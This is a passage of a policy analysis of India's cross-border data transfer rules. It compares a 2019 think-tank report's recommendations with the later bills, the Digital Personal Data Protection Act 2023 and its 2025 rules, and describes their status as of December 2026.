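- estimate the risk of retaliation and of a fragmented internet;
- estimate the cost of new services reaching India late, or not at all.

These recommendations are the best supported of the nine, because they hold whatever localisation costs. For instance, consultation before the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) directive took effect could have settled whether firms could process data abroad. The advice on overlap is just as relevant now. According to the RBI, the securities regulator issued its own storage and processing rules for cloud services in 2023, and the insurance regulator requires companies to keep all insurance records in India.

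The other two recommendations are alternatives to compulsory localisation. The government should improve the wider digital economy so that companies choose to store data in India, and it should strengthen cybersecurity while letting companies share information about fraud and attacks across borders. The companies interviewed made a similar point about infrastructure and skills. These proposals are sensible but general, and the authors do not estimate what they would cost or how long they would take.

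### Mirroring and the missing verdict

Kathuria and colleagues accept mirroring because it gives the Indian authorities local access to data at a lower cost than hard localisation, although the cost depends on how often the company must update the copy. Mirroring and bilateral agreements were the most popular alternatives in the survey. But the authors recommend mirroring only for selected critical datasets, and only if transfer agreements fail to give the government what it needs.

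They contrast mirroring with the RBI directive, which they say "completely bans cross-border flow of data". That is too strong, given the exceptions for foreign processing and for the foreign leg of a payment.

Their support for mirroring is also somewhat at odds with their argument about the police. If American law stops a company from handing over messages stored in Mumbai, it also stops the company from handing over a mirrored copy. Mirroring would help most where an Indian regulator already has clear authority over the company, as the RBI has over payment operators. It would do little to help the police get messages from an American messaging app, which was the harder problem.

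The authors decline to judge localisation as a whole because governments often adopt it for reasons that economics cannot settle. For example, an American social enterprise that worked on Indian government projects told them in an interview that the government wanted all information on its welfare schemes stored in India, even if this delayed the projects. The authors treat the delay as a drawback that the government was willing to accept, and do not say that it was wrong to do so.

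Their neutrality does not extend to hard localisation, which they repeatedly call "forced". Their recommendations consistently favour less restrictive measures. They suggest that even critical personal data may not need to stay in India if transfer agreements can meet the government's objectives.

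## From the 2019 bill to the Act and its rules

The government introduced a new data protection bill in December 2019, a few weeks after Kathuria and his co-authors published their report. It later withdrew that bill, consulted on a different one, passed an Act and issued rules under it, and the terms for sending data abroad changed at almost every step. A search found nothing by Kathuria on the bills from 2019 onwards, the Act or the rules, so whether he approves of the outcome is unknown. The outcome can still be compared with what the 2019 report recommended.

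### The 2019 bill and the committee's changes

The 2018 draft had required companies to keep a copy of nearly all personal data in India. The Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019 dropped that duty for ordinary data, such as a customer's name and delivery address, and kept storage rules for only two classes. Sensitive personal data, which still included health and financial records, could go abroad but had to "continue to be stored in India" (mirroring). Critical personal data could "only be processed in India" (hard localisation), and the government would again decide later what counted as critical. IAPP's *Why de-localizing data helps India's position*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, overstates the rule for sensitive data by describing it as having to be stored only in India.

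Under the 2019 bill, a hospital group in Delhi that wanted a laboratory in Singapore to analyse its patients' scans would have had to keep a copy of the scans in India and obtain each patient's explicit consent to the transfer. It would also have needed a contract cleared by the proposed Data Protection Authority, a government finding that Singapore protected such data adequately, or the Authority's permission for that specific purpose. The new wording made consent binding, which the 2018 draft had failed to do.

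The bill partly addressed the 2019 report's objection to blanket localisation, but less than it appears to, because companies often hold ordinary and sensitive data together. A shop that stores addresses with payment details would have had to separate them or keep a copy of everything.

Parliament sent the bill to a joint committee, which took two years and tabled its report on 16 December 2021. Localisation was the most contentious subject in the report, according to Law.asia. The committee kept both storage rules and tightened the conditions for transfer. The Authority would have to consult the government before approving a contract, and sensitive data sent to an approved country could not be passed on to a foreign government without India's consent. The committee also wanted a deadline for foreign companies to bring to India copies of the sensitive and critical data they already held,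 whereas the 2018 draft and the 2019 bill had imposed costs mainly on future operations.

Cross-Border Data Forum's *Personal Data Protection Bill* (2022), reprinted from the *Economic Times* of July 2022, objected that the critical category was undefined and could be broad, and that the bill set no limits on the Indian government's access to personal data. The lack of limits is a serious objection to localisation as a privacy measure, since a rule that brings data within reach of the Indian authorities protects people only if the law also restrains those authorities.

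The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, said it did so because the committee had proposed 81 amendments and the government was working on a comprehensive legal framework instead.

### The 2022 draft and a divided industry

The next draft appeared in November 2022 and had no storage rule. The law firm Clyde & Co notes in *Key Takeaways* (2022) that it dropped the duty to keep critical data in India, and interprets this as flexibility towards commercial interests. The government would instead "notify such countries or territories" to which companies could send personal data, on terms it would specify. PwC's *Government introduces Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022* (2022) describes the change as an easing of the localisation norms.

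How much the draft eased the restrictions depended on a list of permitted countries that the government had not yet published. The Delhi hospital would no longer have had to keep a second copy of its scans, but it could not have been sure it was allowed to send them to Singapore until the government listed Singapore. The draft did not state outright that transfers to unlisted countries were illegal, although that was the natural reading. It also gave no test for choosing countries beyond the "factors" the government considered necessary. A short list, or a long delay in publishing one, could have restricted ordinary personal data more than the 2019 bill had.

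Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel, India's biggest telecoms operators, and the payments company Paytm reportedly thought the draft too permissive, opposing transfers even to "trusted" countries and wanting Indians' data stored only in India. Business Standard's *Personal data* attributes this to the *Economic Times* and contrasts it with the position of IAMAI, which sponsored the 2019 report.

The split is consistent with the report's survey, in which some local firms expected to gain from localisation. Airtel had a second reason to favour local storage, because its subsidiary Nxtra sells data-centre space.

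### Section 16 of the Act

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act (DPDP Act) in August 2023, and its transfer clause reversed the approach of the 2022 draft. Section 16 lets the government "restrict the transfer of personal data" to a country by notification (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023). Data can go to any other country. Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) calls this a negative list.

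The Act has no separate classes of sensitive and critical data and does not require a copy to be kept in India. Its definition of processing includes storage, so the Delhi hospital could have its records both stored and analysed in Singapore. It would not need approval for the destination unless the government had restricted Singapore.

Section 16 does not specify what would justify a restriction. The 2019 bill tied the approval of countries to adequate protection of the data. Under section 16, the government could restrict a country because of a weak privacy law, a security threat or a diplomatic quarrel. A company choosing where to build a data centre therefore has little basis for judging whether its choice will remain lawful.

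The section also preserves any Indian law that provides "a higher degree of protection for or restriction on transfer". Section 38 gives the Act priority over conflicting laws, so without this exception a card network might have argued that the general freedom to transfer data overrode the RBI directive. The directive therefore still applies in full, and the Act has changed nothing for the global payment companies that Kathuria and his colleagues interviewed.

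Section 17 also exempts Indian outsourcing firms from section 16 and most of the Act's other duties when they process the data of people outside India under a contract with a foreign client. They must still keep the data secure. A firm in Bengaluru that handles a German insurer's claims can therefore send the files back even if India has restricted transfers to Germany. The exemption protects part of the digital services trade that the 2019 estimate could not measure, but a foreign government could still retaliate by stopping the data from reaching India.

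The Act relies on duties that stay with the company wherever it sends the data. It applies to processing abroad connected with offering goods or services to people in India, and it makes a data fiduciary responsible for contractors that process data on its behalf. The hospital would therefore have to answer for a leak at the Singapore laboratory. Varma and Kathuria suggested regulating companies in much this way in their 2018 column. This is a sound way to deal with breaches, provided that the Indian authorities can enforce the duties against a company with few assets or staff in India.

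### What the 2025 rules add

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published draft rules in January 2025 and the final *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* that November. Two of the final rules, 15 and 13(4), relate to localisation. Commentary written before November 2025 often uses their draft numbers, 14 and 12(4).

Rule 15 allows companies to transfer personal data out of India, subject to any requirements the government sets "in respect of making such personal data available to any foreign State". These requirements can also cover that state's agencies and people or bodies it controls. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*, a comparison with the draft, summarises the rule as permitting transfers unless the government imposes conditions or restrictions. The rule is narrower, because its conditions concern who may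 obtain the data, not simply where it goes. The hospital could send its scans to the private laboratory in Singapore, but the government could require it to seek permission before Singapore's health ministry saw them.

Rule 15 responds to the fear of foreign surveillance more directly than a storage rule does, and the parliamentary committee had wanted a similar safeguard in 2021. But if an American court ordered a cloud provider under the CLOUD Act to hand over Indian records, and an Indian order under rule 15 forbade it, the provider would have to break one country's law. Only an agreement between the two governments could reliably prevent this.

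Rule 13(4) brings back hard localisation for significant data fiduciaries, which are companies or other bodies that the government names for extra duties because of factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data, the risk to people's rights or the security of the state. The government may specify personal data that these bodies must process on condition that it "is not transferred outside the territory of India". The ban also covers traffic data about its flow. If the government named the Delhi hospital group as a significant data fiduciary and specified medical scans, the group could no longer use the Singapore laboratory, even if it kept a full copy of the scans in India.

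This closely resembles the category of critical personal data in the earlier bills. The government again decides what stays in India, and it can do so after companies have built their systems. The new rule is narrower because it binds only the companies the government has named, and the government may excuse start-ups from these extra duties. But it is also stricter, because the 2019 bill would have let critical data leave India for emergency medical treatment or, in some cases, to an approved country, and rule 13(4) contains no such exceptions. The Act's general exemptions, such as those for legal claims and outsourcing, would still apply.

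The government may specify data only after a committee recommends it. The committee must include officials from the ministry and may include officials from other ministries, but the rule does not require outside experts or set criteria for choosing the data. Malviya and Singh (2025), in *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime*, criticise this broad discretion in the draft and point out that the government could block a transfer however safe the destination. Their criticism applies equally to the final text. A ban that ignores the destination is hard to justify as protection for the individual, though it might make sense for a small class of data whose exposure would endanger the state, such as the health records of military officers.

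The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Act allows rules to impose further measures on significant data fiduciaries only if those measures are "consistent with the provisions of this Act", and section 16 provides for restrictions by country, not by type of data. A company could argue that rule 13(4) creates a power that Parliament did not grant. The government could reply that section 10, on significant data fiduciaries, is a separate source of power, and that section 16 leaves room for stricter laws.

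### The position in December 2026

Most of this is not yet in force. The government is bringing the Act into effect in three stages. The first, in November 2025, covered the definitions and the provisions that set up the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and impose fines. The registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent, followed a year later. The main duties, including section 16 and rules 13 and 15, take effect on 13 May 2027. In *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, Sharma (2026) gives company boards that date as their deadline.

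Until then the 2011 rules under the Information Technology Act continue to apply, because the repeal of the section under which they were made also takes effect only in May 2027. Those rules allow a company to send sensitive data abroad only if the recipient ensures the same level of protection, and only if the person consents or the transfer is necessary for a contract with that person. On paper, the general law on sending a medical record abroad is stricter in December 2026 than it will be under section 16, although the new Act's other duties on consent and security will be more demanding.

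The government does not appear to have restricted any country or category of data so far. A restriction could not bind companies yet, because the powers to impose one are not in force. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers a government order to resolve difficulties with the Act, but that order dealt with consent for children and people with disabilities and the duty to carry out data audits.

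The Board exists in law but had no chairperson or members in mid-November. Hindustan Times reported in *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026) that the ministry had invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May but, according to an official, had not finalised the appointments by 14 November. Consent managers were affected first. Verma (2026) explains in *DPDP Dilemma* that they have been entitled to apply for registration since 13 November, but they must apply to the Board.

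The vacancies will matter more for transfers after May, because the Board has to impose the fines for breaches and is meant to receive the yearly audit reports that could show whether a company had sent specified data abroad. The Act's schedule sets a maximum fine of 150 crore rupees (1.5 billion) for breaching the duties of a significant data fiduciary, which would include rule 13(4), and 50 crore for breaching a restriction under section 16.

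The Act also faces a challenge in the Supreme Court. The Digital News Publishers Association, whose 21 members include companies in the Ambani and Adani business groups, argues that the lack of an exemption for journalism will hinder reporting. On 27 October the court asked the government to respond but refused to suspend the law without hearing it first, as Roy and Chatterjee (2026), in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*, report. It listed the case for 17 November together with petitions already pending, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026). Earlier petitions attack a change that the Act made to the Right to Information Act, which removed a public-interest ground for disclosing personal information, as described by Roy, in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal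 information?*

One part of the publishers' case affects the argument over localisation, although the case is not about transfers. The publishers object to section 36 and rule 23, which let the government demand information from any data fiduciary. They call this an "unbridled and standardless authority" with no judicial oversight. Rule 23 goes some way towards the disclosure law that Varma and Kathuria had found missing in 2018, since a schedule to the rules lists the purposes for which information may be demanded and the officials who may demand it. The rule does not depend on where the data is stored, which weakens the case for localisation as a means of access. But if the publishers are right about the missing safeguards, the rule also strengthens the 2019 report's warning that keeping data in India could expose people to their own government.

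### The outcome and the report's recommendations

The Act's approach to transfers is close to what Kathuria and his co-authors wanted, because companies may send data abroad unless the government objects. It goes further than they did by dropping mirroring, which they had accepted as a fallback. Rule 13(4), however, imposes hard localisation rather than mirroring on any data the government specifies. Neither the Act nor the rules reform the MLAT system or set up agreements with other countries on access to data, which was the report's main alternative to localisation.

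The report had also recommended that the government avoid overlap between the general law and sectoral rules. Under Section 16, the stricter rule continues to apply, but the number of rules is not reduced. An insurer that takes card payments will still have to check the Act, the insurance regulator's requirements and the RBI directive before moving its records. This is clearer than the position in 2018, but it gives regulators no reason to align their rules.

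Consultation has improved more visibly since the RBI directive. The government published the 2022 draft for comment, and later gave the public 45 days to respond to the draft rules. PIB, the government's press office, counts 6,915 responses. That figure measures participation rather than influence, and the transfer rule kept the same principle after the consultation. The more important gap is that the government does not have to consult anyone outside it before restricting a country under section 16 or specifying data under rule 13(4). These decisions will determine companies' costs more than the framework will.

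In their report, Kathuria and his colleagues recommended that the government estimate the economic effects of its rules before adopting them. Neither section 16 nor rule 13 requires the government to do so. Rule 13 requires significant data fiduciaries to carry out a similar-sounding "Data Protection Impact Assessment" every twelve months, but in that assessment a company examines the risks that its own processing poses to people's rights.

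The points of agreement do not show that the report influenced the law. The parliamentary committee tightened the transfer rules two years after the report appeared, and the government changed course only in 2022, by which time many others had also criticised localisation. Foreign technology companies, trading partners and Indian exporters all had reasons to want freer transfers, and any of them could have influenced the government more than a think-tank report.
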